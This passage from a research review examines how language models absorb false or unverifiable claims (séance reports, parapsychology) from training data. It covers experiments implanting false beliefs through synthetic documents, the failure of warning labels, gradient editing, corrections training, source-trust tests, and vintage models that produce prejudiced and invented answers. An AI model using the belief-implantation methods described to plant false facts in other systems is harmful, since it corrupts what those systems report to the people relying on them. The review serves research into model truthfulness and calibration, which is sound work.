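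Ghost stories are more like scattered errors. The 702 accounts in *Phantasms of the Living* involve different people, places and dates, and one account is little help in predicting the details of another. But many describe a figure that appeared around the time of someone's death, so a model could learn the general claim that such apparitions occur even if it retained almost none of the details.

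Parapsychology falls somewhere in between. Its papers share a vocabulary and often reach the same conclusion, but its theories do not predict which guesses will be right. If a theory treats successes as evidence of psi and attributes failures to a "negative" gift, it fits any result. A model may learn the field's conclusions more easily than any systematic account of how telepathy works.

There are reasons to doubt the comparison. The largest model in these experiments had about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than today's best. The contrast did not shrink between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, but nobody knows whether that continues in larger models. Mathematics is also unusual because a problem has one correct answer and a researcher can list the likely mistakes. Krestnikov also tested Wikipedia text, replacing names according to one fixed scheme throughout the false passages.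 Models chose the true passage 46–49% of the time, so they did not filter out consistent falsehood there either, though a swapped name is much simpler than a doctrine.

A more serious difficulty is that the rest of a real corpus contradicts many doctrines. Homeopathy, for example, conflicts with chemistry, whereas the false algebra had no consequences outside its own problems. When Krestnikov added steps that checked answers through other kinds of calculation, pair accuracy against a consistent false rule rose from 47% to 71% in the smallest model and from 51% to 60.5% in the 86-million-parameter model. These figures may be inflated, since the paper did not measure the share for this experiment, but they fit Slocum and colleagues' finding that a false law of gravity is harder to implant than a false news event. Contradictions should help most when the corpus spells them out, because a model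 may not connect a homeopathy page with a chemistry textbook by itself.

The proportion of false text also matters. A small model preferred the false rule in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed it, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Consistent doctrines may therefore be riskiest where rebuttals are rare, as they are for magnet therapy.

Scattered false claims can also mislead a model. In the experiments, the training data included a correct solution to every problem that had a one-off mistake, but a Victorian ghost story usually has no competing account.

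Researchers could test whether coherence matters outside mathematics by inventing a medical doctrine in which one false principle determines the treatment for every illness. They would train one model on documents that follow the principle, and another on the same documents with the treatments shuffled among the illnesses so that no principle connects them. Both training sets would also include the same number of documents giving the correct treatments. If coherence matters, the first model should assign less probability to the correct treatments than the second does, and it should also apply the false principle to illnesses that its training documents never mentioned.

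## Do models discount unreliable sources, and do warning labels help?

Language models can learn to absorb less from a source that has been wrong before, but experiments have shown this only with artificial data, and the effect is small. Warning labels on training documents do little. Models trained on text explicitly labeled false usually still treat its claims as true, unless the claims are absurd. Training a model on corrections works better, and so does changing the training updates, but neither method suits claims that nobody can check, such as ghost stories.

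### Learning which sources to trust

Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment showed that a model can learn which authors tend to be right, but not that it absorbs less from the others. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it does, using source labels with no inherent meaning.

The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random alias, so that a question might ask what "xyz" did for a living. Separate training examples, called definitions, linked an alias to a name. Each definition carried one of two random six-character strings as a source label. Definitions with one label were always right, and those with the other were always wrong. If a correct definition linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the questions and answers about "xyz" were true of Cleopatra.

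After training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on this mixture, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained it again on definitions of new aliases, without any questions or answers. All the new definitions were correct, whichever label they had, but the model answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had the reliable label. Nothing in the second round rewarded this difference, because the model predicted both kinds of definition equally well. It had learned in the first round to make less use of text with the unreliable label. The researchers call the differences small but significant, and found them across 20 repetitions.

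The researchers' best explanation involves gradients, the adjustments to a model's internal numbers that would make a piece of text more probable. They compared the gradient from each new definition with the gradients from the matching questions and answers. These were more alike when the definition had the reliable label, so learning the definition also did more to improve the answers. The cause of this similarity is still unclear.

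A probe of the model's activations could not identify which label had accompanied an alias's definition. The label apparently affected how much the model learned from the definition without leaving a record that the model could use later. If ordinary training works the same way, a model that learned a claim from a spiritualist newspaper could not later use the claim's source to discount it.

The researchers also tried labels that were reliable only 95% of the time. The model then relied more on the label than on whether a definition fitted the questions and answers. It learned the good source's occasional false definitions more readily than true ones from the bad source. Relying on labels in this way would usually help with fringe material, but the model would also accept an error in a respected journal, such as "vegetative electron microscopy", and discount an accurate description of a randomised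 trial in a parapsychology journal.

A model can learn whether a source is reliable only from the rest of its training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore warn that widespread conspiracy theories could mislead a model by appearing to support one another. They stress that they used only toy datasets.

Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in more realistic text and found almost none. They had a language model edit their synthetic documents in four ways. One version attributed the false claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third to nobody in particular. Belief was the same in all three cases. The fourth version replaced technical terms with everyday language, which lowered belief somewhat on some tests. The drop was clearest when the model chose between full descriptions of the true and false worlds. Those descriptions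 are highly technical, so the drop may reflect a mismatch in vocabulary rather than less trust in plain language. The rewriting also made the documents more generic.

These results can be reconciled. In the experiment with aliases, a label predicted whether other training text would agree with a definition. In the synthetic documents, the source names predicted nothing because every source made the same claim and no text contradicted it. Most of the claims also had 40,000 supporting documents, which may have been enough to hide a small effect. A real corpus probably falls between these two cases. It contains plenty of text that contradicts a famous conspiracy site, but an obscure journal may appear too rarely for a model to learn how reliable it is.

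### Putting the address before the text

Developers usually discard a document's source before pretraining, which leaves the model to guess it from the style and content. Metadata conditioning puts the source back by placing it before the text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, did this in two stages:

1. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with the domain name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model reads the address, but only its predictions of the document's own words count towards training.
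2. For the last 10%, the documents come without addresses, so that the model gets used to working without them.

The last stage is necessary because users rarely supply an address. A model that had seen addresses throughout training scored 28.8% on a difficult science test when it was given none, while an ordinary model scored 42.7%.

With both stages, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Users could also steer the model with the addresses. It scored 60.9% on a test of common sense when each question followed the address of a trivia site, but 53.6% when the address was that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Even invented addresses could help. The model had evidently linked addresses with kinds of writing, much as the persona hypothesis would predict.

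The model learned well even when Gao and colleagues replaced the readable addresses with scrambled codes. They concluded that addresses mainly serve to group documents from the same source, which a code can do without indicating whether the source is reliable.

Labels that describe quality have been less useful. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu with three kinds of label: the full web address, the classifier's quality score, and the document's topic and format. Only the address made training faster. When the test prompts included five worked examples, a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Without examples, the two scored nearly the same, at 46.9% and 46.7%. Adding the quality score to the address cancelled the benefit.

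The quality scores were unlikely to help because FineWeb-Edu's filter had already removed the low-scoring pages and because the scores do not measure accuracy. A label such as "retracted" or "contradicted by later experiments" might work better, but someone would have to check the documents.

Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gains from the two-stage method, perhaps because they used different data, models and test software. Neither study is good evidence about truthfulness, which none of Fan and colleagues' nine benchmarks measures. Gao and colleagues did use TruthfulQA, and the score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. But they trained each model only once, and with 817 questions a 3.3-point difference could easily be chance. An ordinary model trained on 50% more data scored 37.8%.

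A domain name may also be the wrong label for archival material, since archive.org hosts both psychical research and chemistry textbooks. The original publication's title, publisher and date would distinguish them, if the collection's records include these details.

### Judging sources in the prompt

A model also has to judge sources after training, for example when a search tool adds web pages to its prompt. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined how well models do this. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so that no model could already know the facts. The documents imitated sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. Each came with a web address, except for the least trustworthy kind, which were rambling and conspiratorial and had no known source.

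The test has three tasks, and in each the prompt tells the model to disregard untrustworthy sources. In the simplest, only an untrustworthy document contains the answer, and the model should say that it does not know. In another, a reliable document and an unreliable one give different figures, and the model should choose the reliable figure. The remaining task asks for a factual summary based on both documents, without anything found only in the unreliable one. The table gives error rates for the conspiratorial documents, with *Britannica* as the reliable source where there is one:

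| Error | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered from the conspiratorial document alone | 96.2% | 99.3% | 46.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Failed to give *Britannica*'s figure | 32.5% | 11.2% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Used the conspiratorial document in a summary | 40.2% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 26.8% | 42.2% |

Most of the models could handle a direct conflict between sources but would repeat almost anything if it was the only answer available. This is worrying for fringe topics, because an obscure apparition may be described in only one document. However, the strict scoring counts every response except abstaining as an error, even one that attributes the figure to an anonymous document. For many users, that would be the most helpful reply.

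All the models could identify the better sources when Ahdritz and Kleiman asked them directly, so their errors did not come from an inability to recognise a bad source. In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, then included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. Models that reason in writing before they answer generally did better, but larger models often did no better than smaller ones in the same family. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so today's best models may make far fewer of these errors.

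Errors were also more common when the sources looked alike. The researchers paired 413 real Reuters articles with articles on the same events from unreliable outlets and inserted a small contradiction into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate rose from an average of 20.3% on the synthetic documents to 28.8% on these pairs, and Gemini's rose from 9.3% to 24.0%. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the similar writing styles made the articles harder to tell apart. Parapsychology papers may be difficult for models for the same reason.

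The preference for governments and newspapers that Schuster and colleagues found in 13 open models comes from a more tightly controlled test. They gave each model two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's nationality, and measured

preference = P(answer A with sources named) − P(answer A without sources)

Suppose a model assigns answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 60% when the prompt attributes A to a government agency and B to a social media user. Its preference for the agency is then 10 percentage points. Both answers were equally plausible without sources, so the difference reflects the sources rather than the claims.

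Every model preferred a claim with any named source to one without, and most gave slightly more weight to people with academic titles. Both preferences would help a fringe journal whose authors have doctorates. A preference for government sources could also mislead a model about the CIA's Stargate papers, whose official origin is good evidence that the programme existed but not that remote viewing works.

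Repetition mattered more than the source. When the prompt showed a social media user's table twice, preferences shifted by an average of 30 points, enough for all the models to favour the user over a government agency. Showing two identical tables from different users had about the same effect, at 34 points, but a single table naming both users shifted preferences by only 6 points. The models were responding mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who supported the claim. A corpus can contain several copies of the same ghost story, and a search tool could return all of them, so a model might treat one witness's account as if it came from several witnesses.

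Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but often not enough. Schuster and colleagues then trained a small model to answer as it would have without the repetition. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the original source preferences. The test is a limited guide to fringe claims because the models had to answer without reasoning first and the sources did not include spiritual teachers. Two equally plausible nationalities are also easier to swap than an orthodox and a paranormal explanation of the same event.

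### Why warnings on documents fail

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a warning at the top of a synthetic document would stop models from believing its false claim. A one-sentence warning said that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the claim and identified the errors. Both warnings weakened belief in egregious claims, such as the false law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. More conspicuous wording did not help, even when the warning said that the document came from "Makebelievistan".

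The models could interpret the warnings. When shown a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, they easily identified it as false. But they did not apply that ability while being trained on the text.

Instructing the model to pretend worked much better. This experiment used conversations instead of documents as training text. Each conversation began with a list of false claims, labeled as false, and an instruction to act as if they were true. When the researchers removed the instruction after training, the model no longer treated the claims as true. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned the falsehoods as part of a role and kept them separate from its usual answers. The same instruction was less effective in front of ordinary documents, which make up most of a pretraining corpus.

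Models' tendency to treat documents as true despite such warnings is called negation neglect. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) credits the term to Harry Mayne and colleagues, who trained models on synthetic documents claiming that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each document had strong warnings before and after it that the story was false, but the trained models still treated it as true.

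One possible reason, which Penman raises, is that the warning is such a small part of the text. When a 25-token warning is added to a 500-token document, more than 95% of the tokens still present the claim as true. The warning is also absent when a user later asks about the claim.

The experiment with aliases suggests another reason. Its questions and answers showed that one label went with wrong definitions, so the label helped the model predict other text. In the tests of warnings, nothing else in the training data contradicted the false claims, so using the warnings never improved the model's predictions. If this is right, warnings might work better in a corpus that also contains the correct information. Researchers could test this by training a model on labelled falsehoods together with the true answers, then on new falsehoods with the same label and no answers.

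### Changing the update instead of the text

Penman left the documents unlabelled and changed what the model learned from them. A set of small networks adds a correction to each gradient before the model's internal numbers change:

edited gradient = ordinary gradient + correction

These networks calculate the correction from the model's activations, its ordinary gradient and what it has already learned. They operate only during training, so the finished model runs as usual.

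The networks first have to learn which corrections to make. Penman used about 40,000 synthetic documents on 4,000 subjects, plus four larger sets of documents about false claims. One copy of the model answered questions about each subject after a prompt that labeled the material as fictional. A second copy trained on the same documents without that prompt, while the networks edited its gradients. Penman then adjusted the networks to bring the second copy's answers closer to the first's. Penman also included unrelated questions to keep the model's other answers unchanged. After about 190 H100 GPU-hours, the networks were ready to use on new documents.

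The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, treated the content as false after training. Neither the networks nor the model had seen these subjects before:

| Subject of the documents | No warning | Warnings before and after | Edited gradient, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's Olympic gold medal | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| An invented dentist in Portland | 30% | 0% | 76% |
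| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| 50 other invented subjects | 7% | 12% | 94% |

The results with warnings average 9%, no better than those without. The 0% for the dentist does not show that warnings backfire, because the 30% is very uncertain. For gradient editing, the abstract gives about 91%, but the four results in the table average 88%. General ability did not suffer, and the model's TruthfulQA score stayed at 70% after training.

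The biographies of invented novelists are the closest match to an unverifiable report, because they contradicted nothing the model had already learned. With ordinary training, the model accepted nearly all of them, and the warnings made no difference.

Even so, "fictional" is the wrong description for most fringe material. Mrs Smith's letter about a ghost is a real letter, and a parapsychology paper usually reports a real experiment. A more relevant version of the networks taught the model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted the documents as a test. The model then treated the content as false in 90–99% of cases, depending on the subject. It mentioned Redwood in 79% of the answers in which it rejected the claims about the dentist, but in only 10% of those about Sheeran, where fewer questions called for it. It never mentioned Redwood in answers to neutral questions.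 Similar training might teach a model to say that a claim comes from an unconfirmed nineteenth-century report, but Penman did not test this.

Penman tried the method only on this one model, and only by training a small set of added weights while the original ones stayed fixed. Each new description requires another set of networks, and someone still has to decide which documents to treat this way. The effect disappears if the model learns in smaller steps than the networks were prepared for, which could be a problem in pretraining.

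A simpler technique did at least as well where Penman tried it. The model trains on the documents normally, but also learns to answer more like a copy of itself whose prompt says the material is fictional. After this training, the model rejected the Sheeran claim 95% of the time and the dentist claim 100% of the time. However, the technique requires new questions and answers for every subject, which would be a lot to produce for a large archive.

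### Training on corrections

A developer can also include false claims on purpose and train the model to correct them. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, call this model immunization. They argue that models learn from misinformation how to make a claim persuasive, for example by writing "some experts believe" or citing a study that does not exist. Deleting particular falsehoods does not remove these patterns. A model trained to correct false claims might also recognise new ones that use the same techniques.

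Corrections may work better than warning labels because they train the model to respond to a false claim by correcting it. With a warning label, the model is still trained to write the false document.

Raza and colleagues collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science, each with a correction based on the work of fact-checkers. They mixed these with 30,609 true question-and-answer pairs, so false claims made up 5% of the examples. Training on this mixture raised the average TruthfulQA score of four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters from 40.1% to 52.5%. The models also rejected 76.0% of 200 false claims that had not appeared in training, up from 45.8%. Their MMLU scores fell by only half a point.

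The benefit carried over to other subjects, though not completely. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2% of new false claims about health, 68.5% about science and 61.8% about politics. The number of false claims also mattered:

| Share of false claims in training | False claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
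| 10% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

The steady rise suggests that the corrections themselves helped. But the comparison is with the original models, not with copies trained on the true pairs alone, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

A high rejection rate also doesn't show good calibration, since a model that rejected every claim would score 100%. Such training might just teach a model to reject claims more often, the same shortcut that Alpaca may have learned. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that too much of this training could make models refuse reasonable questions. To test whether calibration improves, they would need to add true claims that sound false, such as that a French royal commission once tested animal magnetism, and measure the model's confidence in both the true and the false claims.

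Pairing false claims with corrections is best suited to discredited science. A developer could pair Blondlot's claim that water blocks N-rays with an account of Wood's visit to his laboratory. Telepathy is harder because the correction would have to give a probability and describe the evidence on both sides, and for an unverifiable report there is no correction to give. Raza and colleagues recommend using only clearly discredited claims and adding human oversight for contested ones.

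### A séance report with a warning and with attribution

Developers can always add attribution to an unverifiable report. There is a little evidence that the form of a disclaimer matters. In an informal test, attributing a claim to a fiction author or adding a credible expert's denial worked better than a bare denial, but the test was too small to show how much better.

Suppose an archive contains this séance report, which is invented for illustration, and a developer adds a warning:

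> Warning: the following account is false. On 3 March 1887, Mrs Hale attended a séance in Leeds. The table rose a foot from the floor. A voice gave the name of her dead brother and told her where he had hidden a letter.

The warning applies to the whole report, but the sentences after it are still plain assertions. As the model trains on them, it learns to continue "The table" with "rose a foot from the floor", just as it would from a true account. Training software also often splits long documents into pieces, and unless the developer repeats the warning, only the first piece will include it.

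The warning is also inaccurate, because nobody knows that the whole account is false. Mrs Hale may well have attended a séance, and she may have seen the table move because somebody lifted it. A model that followed the warning would become too confident that none of this happened.

The developer could instead rewrite the report so that every sentence makes clear whose claim it is:

> In a letter dated 9 March 1887, Mrs Hale described a séance in Leeds six days earlier. She wrote that the table rose a foot from the floor, and that a voice gave her dead brother's name and told her where he had hidden a letter. She did not say whether anyone found the hidden letter, and no other account of the evening survives.

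If the letter is genuine, every sentence in this version is true. A model could learn all of it without learning that a spirit spoke. The attribution also remains if the software splits the text, because each sentence about the séance names Mrs Hale or refers back to her.

None of the experiments with warnings tested a rewrite like this, so it could still fail. A model might learn "the table rose" and lose "she wrote that", especially if thousands of letters describe the same thing. In the closest evidence, a side experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, a marker inside the sentence had some effect, but not a dependable one. The experiment replaced their random labels with "is" and "is not". Questions about whom an alias referred to showed that the model had absorbed the "is" statements better, but questions about that person's attributes, such as their country, showed no such difference.

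The developer could help the model estimate how likely it is that Mrs Hale was right by adding what investigators found at similar séances, including how many cases they could and could not explain.

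## What do models trained only on old texts believe?

Models trained only on old texts repeat some of the prejudices in their sources. Nobody seems to have tested whether they also describe telepathy or spirits as real. These vintage models come closest to a natural experiment on the effect of archival material. An ordinary corpus contains Victorian séance reports alongside more than a century of later criticism, but a vintage model's corpus should exclude any criticism published after its cutoff date.

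Some of that early criticism was good. A corpus that ends in 1930 can include Blondlot's papers on N-rays and Wood's 1904 letter criticizing them, as well as *Phantasms of the Living* and Peirce's attack on it. It should not include Soal's telepathy experiments or their exposure as fraud, because both came later.

### Two English models and a modern twin

In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented the largest vintage model they knew of. They trained talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, with the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models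 scored similarly on language understanding and numeracy. The Hugging Face page for talkie offers both models for download, so anyone can compare their answers.

Levine and colleagues wanted talkie to be a chatbot without modern habits, so they began its post-training with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. But they then used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade talkie's answers, and trained talkie on conversations with another, Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this brought in modern influence. The base model, the version before post-training, is therefore better evidence of what talkie learned from the old texts.

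The second model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and an earlier cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes its training on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from Harvard's digitised books. The example answers used in post-training could contain only words from a passage written before the cutoff, plus common function words such as "the".

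Luo and colleagues asked both chat models about historical events from Wikipedia's timelines. A full answer had to give the right year and at least one correct detail not in the question. A partial answer needed only the detail.

| Result | talkie | TypewriterLM |
|---|---|---|
| Events before the cutoff, full answer | 34.5% | 6.2% |
| Events before the cutoff, at least a partial answer | 53.3% | 20.3% |
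| Events after the cutoff, at least a partial answer | 0.9% | 0.6% |

TypewriterLM has learned so little about major events that its failure to mention a belief would be almost no evidence of whether its sources contained that belief. A model's answers also depend on how a researcher asks. Before post-training, talkie gave full answers about only 2.9% of earlier events, although the chat version learned most of its information from the same corpus.

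### How later text gets in

A clean experiment requires a corpus with nothing written after the cutoff, but all the models examined here were trained on some later text. One version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. (The main text of *Introducing talkie* attributes this to an earlier model with 7 billion parameters, but a caption attributes it to the released model.) The released model can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

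Library records cause some of these leaks because they may date a journal by the year it began. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about Czechoslovakia's founding in 1918 to a series on American mineral resources that started in 1882. An earlier version of the model had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently from a congressional journal that started in 1789. The same mistake with the *Journal of the Society for Psychical Research*, which started in 1884, could put telepathy experiments from the 1940s into a Victorian corpus.

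A modern edition of an old book can also contain new text, such as an introduction or footnotes. This would be a particular problem for a test of what a model believes about spiritualism, since the introduction to a medium's memoirs might explain how the medium cheated.

Dating is harder still when books have no publication dates. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a Chinese model on text written before 1840. Liu at first dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. This method matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus was almost entirely text from before 1644, with twentieth-century material scattered through it.

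Developers can search for leaks in the corpus itself. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) reports the most detailed published audit, which covers 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, collected to train three small models. Kocur searched for copyright notices, dates after 1918, and words such as "hitler" and "gestapo". Weaker clues, such as the Polish word for "computer", counted only if the document's spelling also looked modern. Dates alone were unreliable. OCR had turned 1289 into 1989 in one encyclopedia, and a newspaper from 1908 could mention a loan that ran until 1968.

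Kocur's cleaning removed 3,733 of 298,102 documents, 418 of them as duplicates. The number of documents containing "Hitler" fell from 331 to zero. A later check of the literary texts found 90 documents written after 1918, mostly modern translations of older works. Counting every doubtful case, post-1918 text from this source could make up as much as 0.38% of the corpus.

Another approach is to test the trained model. Levine and colleagues measured the probability talkie assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. This is good evidence that the training data lacks most later text, but such tests can miss a small leak. Liu rebuilt the Chinese corpus and found at least four late books still in it, along with 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a medical classic. None of the tests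 on the resulting model revealed this material.

Direct questions can also miss leaks. Luo and colleagues report that talkie gave no full answer about any of 1,025 events after 1930. In an earlier run of the same test, it had correctly dated the New Deal to 1933.

### What vintage models have said

Some of talkie's published answers express views about race and sex that were common in print before 1931. Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, asked talkie whether it would let a black professor teach its child. It said no, because the association would harm the child, and added that black professors should teach only black pupils. They also quote it calling women intellectually inferior to men. The historian Benjamin Breen, in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, describes an answer about the distant future that referred to Heaven and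 "the end of all things terrestrial".

These are individual answers, some to leading questions. They show that talkie can make such claims, but not how often it makes them or whether it would use them in other tasks. The accounts of talkie and TypewriterLM do not seem to include any answers about the ether (the substance that physicists once thought carried light), outdated medicine or spirit mediums.

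It is also hard to tell which year an answer represents. When Breen asked talkie 100 times what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. In one conversation it named James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, as the current president. Breen thinks the manuals used in post-training, one of them from 1859, made the chatbot sound more Victorian than the base model. A model dated to 1930 could therefore give answers that include ideas specialists had abandoned by 1900.

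Other answers are invented. Gizmodo's *Talkie Is a 'Vintage LLM' Trained on Pre-1930 Data* reports that talkie described an 1882 cricket match between England and Australia that never took place. Asked about the real match that year, it got the scores wrong and made up at least one player. Kocur's largest model, which only continues text, completed a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall with the year 1896 and an account of a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. A strange answer may therefore be a fabrication that nobody in the period believed. To check, a researcher would have to look for the claim in the training data, which is difficult with talkie because its data is not public. Luo and colleagues and Kocur released their training data.

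Even a claim that appears throughout the corpus may not have been widely believed. Polay and colleagues point out that talkie's printed sources probably overrepresent white, male and elite writers. The same problem would affect a test of spiritualism, because people who attended séances without publishing anything about them left little for a model to learn from.

### Prejudice in the Polish models

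Kocur measured prejudice more systematically, using the largest of the Polish models, which has 349 million parameters. Given the period headline "The Jewish question in Galicia", it wrote a passage in the style of a demographic study, with invented figures. It gave the number of foreign Jews in the province as 700,000, but three lines away it gave the total as 82,000. A smaller model produced the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness.

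A headline like that makes hostile text more likely, so Kocur also collected 2,577 continuations of prompts that named no national, ethnic or religious group. The model mentioned such a group in 320 of them, or 12.4%. Kocur read a random sample of 32 of these and judged three prejudiced. If the sample is representative, about 1.2% of all the continuations were prejudiced, although with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3%. Language models were too inconsistent to replace reading by hand. When five of them judged an earlier set of 301 continuations, the highest rate of prejudice reported by any model was 6.3 times the lowest.

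Kocur left this behaviour in the models because suppressing it would make them less useful for historical research. A model that never produced antisemitic text would misrepresent the Polish press of the time. But Kocur recommends against offering the models to the public as chatbots without a filter and a clear explanation of what they are.

Talkie's developers released a public chatbot and later added a filter that hides some answers behind a warning that they may be inappropriate. Polay and colleagues argue that the warning should instead say that the answer reflects a narrow and incomplete view of the past. Their wording comes closer to telling readers where the answer comes from, which readers need to know when a report can't be verified.

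### Speaking from a chosen time and place

A historian may want a model to answer as a particular kind of person at a particular date. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, with 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question comes with a context, such as a history of Indian education that an Indian nationalist published in 1922. The right answers come almost entirely from the texts.

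In one version of the test, researchers compare the probabilities that a model gives to the real answer and to several wrong or anachronistic ones. The base version of talkie did best. On questions about missing text, it gave the real answer the highest probability 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its modern twin. On knowledge and inference, the figures were 44.0% and 34.1%. Part of this advantage comes from style, because a model trained on web pages tends to give modern wording a higher probability.

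In the other version, models write their own answers, and a Claude model compares them with the real ones. The scoring is set so that real period text averages 90 on the writing tasks. Recent general-purpose models did much better than talkie:

| Model | Missing text | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
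| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4, given the wrong contexts | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

The low scores for talkie partly reflect its trouble with complicated instructions. Training only on old text also does not teach a model to tell 1850 from 1920, and talkie was not especially good at targeting a date. A classifier judged its prose to be about 13 years too modern on average, compared with 4 years for GPT-6 Astra.

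When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the wrong contexts, its writing score fell by almost 14 points, so it was evidently using the context to decide what to write. The researchers suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that can reflect on the past rather than from models that know nothing about later periods.

### How to test belief in spirits

The published item closest to a test of spiritualism is a *Chronologic* question about what happens to the soul after death. The model must write an answer that could have appeared in *The Theosophical Forum*, an occult magazine, in 1903. A good answer shows that the model can imitate a Theosophist, but not what it would say without that instruction.

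A better test would compare talkie's base model with its twin on pairs of statements, such as "The raps at the séance came from a spirit" and "The raps at the séance came from the medium". For each pair, a researcher would calculate

preference = log P(spirit statement) − log P(ordinary statement)

Some of the difference between the models would come from period wording, so the test also needs control pairs about matters on which opinion has not changed, such as whether a noise in the attic came from rats or the wind. The effect of the old corpus would then be

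effect = (talkie − twin, on séance pairs) − (talkie − twin, on control pairs)

where each term is an average preference. A clearly positive effect would suggest that the archive makes spirits more believable when later criticism is missing. A result near zero would be harder to interpret, because talkie might have learned from the sceptics of its time or might simply know too little about séances. Adding N-rays would help, since Wood had refuted them well before 1930. If talkie still favoured N-rays, criticism from the period would not have been enough.

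The researcher should then check whether the preference affects other tasks, such as advising a widow who wants to contact her husband. Because TypewriterLM's corpus is public, the researcher could also count the documents for and against mediums, as Jia and colleagues did for medical claims.

### Knowing a belief without holding it

Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can remove what a modern model has learned about later events. This is a serious limitation for a historian trying to recover what people expected in 1913, but an advantage for calibration, because a model's own credence should reflect later findings, as with Soal's results.

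*Chronologic* measures how well a model can express an earlier view, but not the model's own credence. To test both, a researcher could ask a model what a Theosophist would have written about the soul in 1903, then ask twice for its own credence that the soul survives death, first in modern English and then in the language of 1903. The first answer should reflect Theosophist beliefs, and the two credences should match. If the persona hypothesis is right, the older wording might raise the model's credence.

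Older wording can also make a modern model less accurate. Luo and colleagues had Claude rewrite multiple-choice questions about everyday activities in old-fashioned prose, for instance changing "baking cookies" to "baking biscuits at the hearth". Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 66% to 54%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36% to 40%. Qwen3-4B is a small model, and the drop may be smaller in the strongest current models, but the result is a reason to test those models on Victorian reports in the original wording.

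Training on later texts can also distort how a model describes the past. Underwood and colleagues found that even the best models exaggerate whatever seems strange about the past, adding too many "thees" and "thous" or making female characters too pious. A model could similarly portray every Victorian psychical researcher as gullible.

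## How do current models judge paranormal and spiritual claims?

Recent language models usually reject paranormal claims when a user asks about them directly. But their ratings of these claims change with the speaker, the wording and the task, and AI research agents will often write a persuasive paper for an absurd claim. None of the studies below varied the training data, so they don't show why models answer as they do.

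### Asking directly

Models were already sceptical in October 2023, when Volk, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) ran 40 simulated interviews with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for *How generative artificial intelligence portrays science*. They used one account with no user profile and four whose profiles expressed different levels of trust in science. ChatGPT called astrology a "pseudoscience" whatever the profile, though it added that many people find comfort or meaning in horoscopes. It also criticised homeopathy, but less strongly. The profiles affected the tone of the answers much more than the substance.

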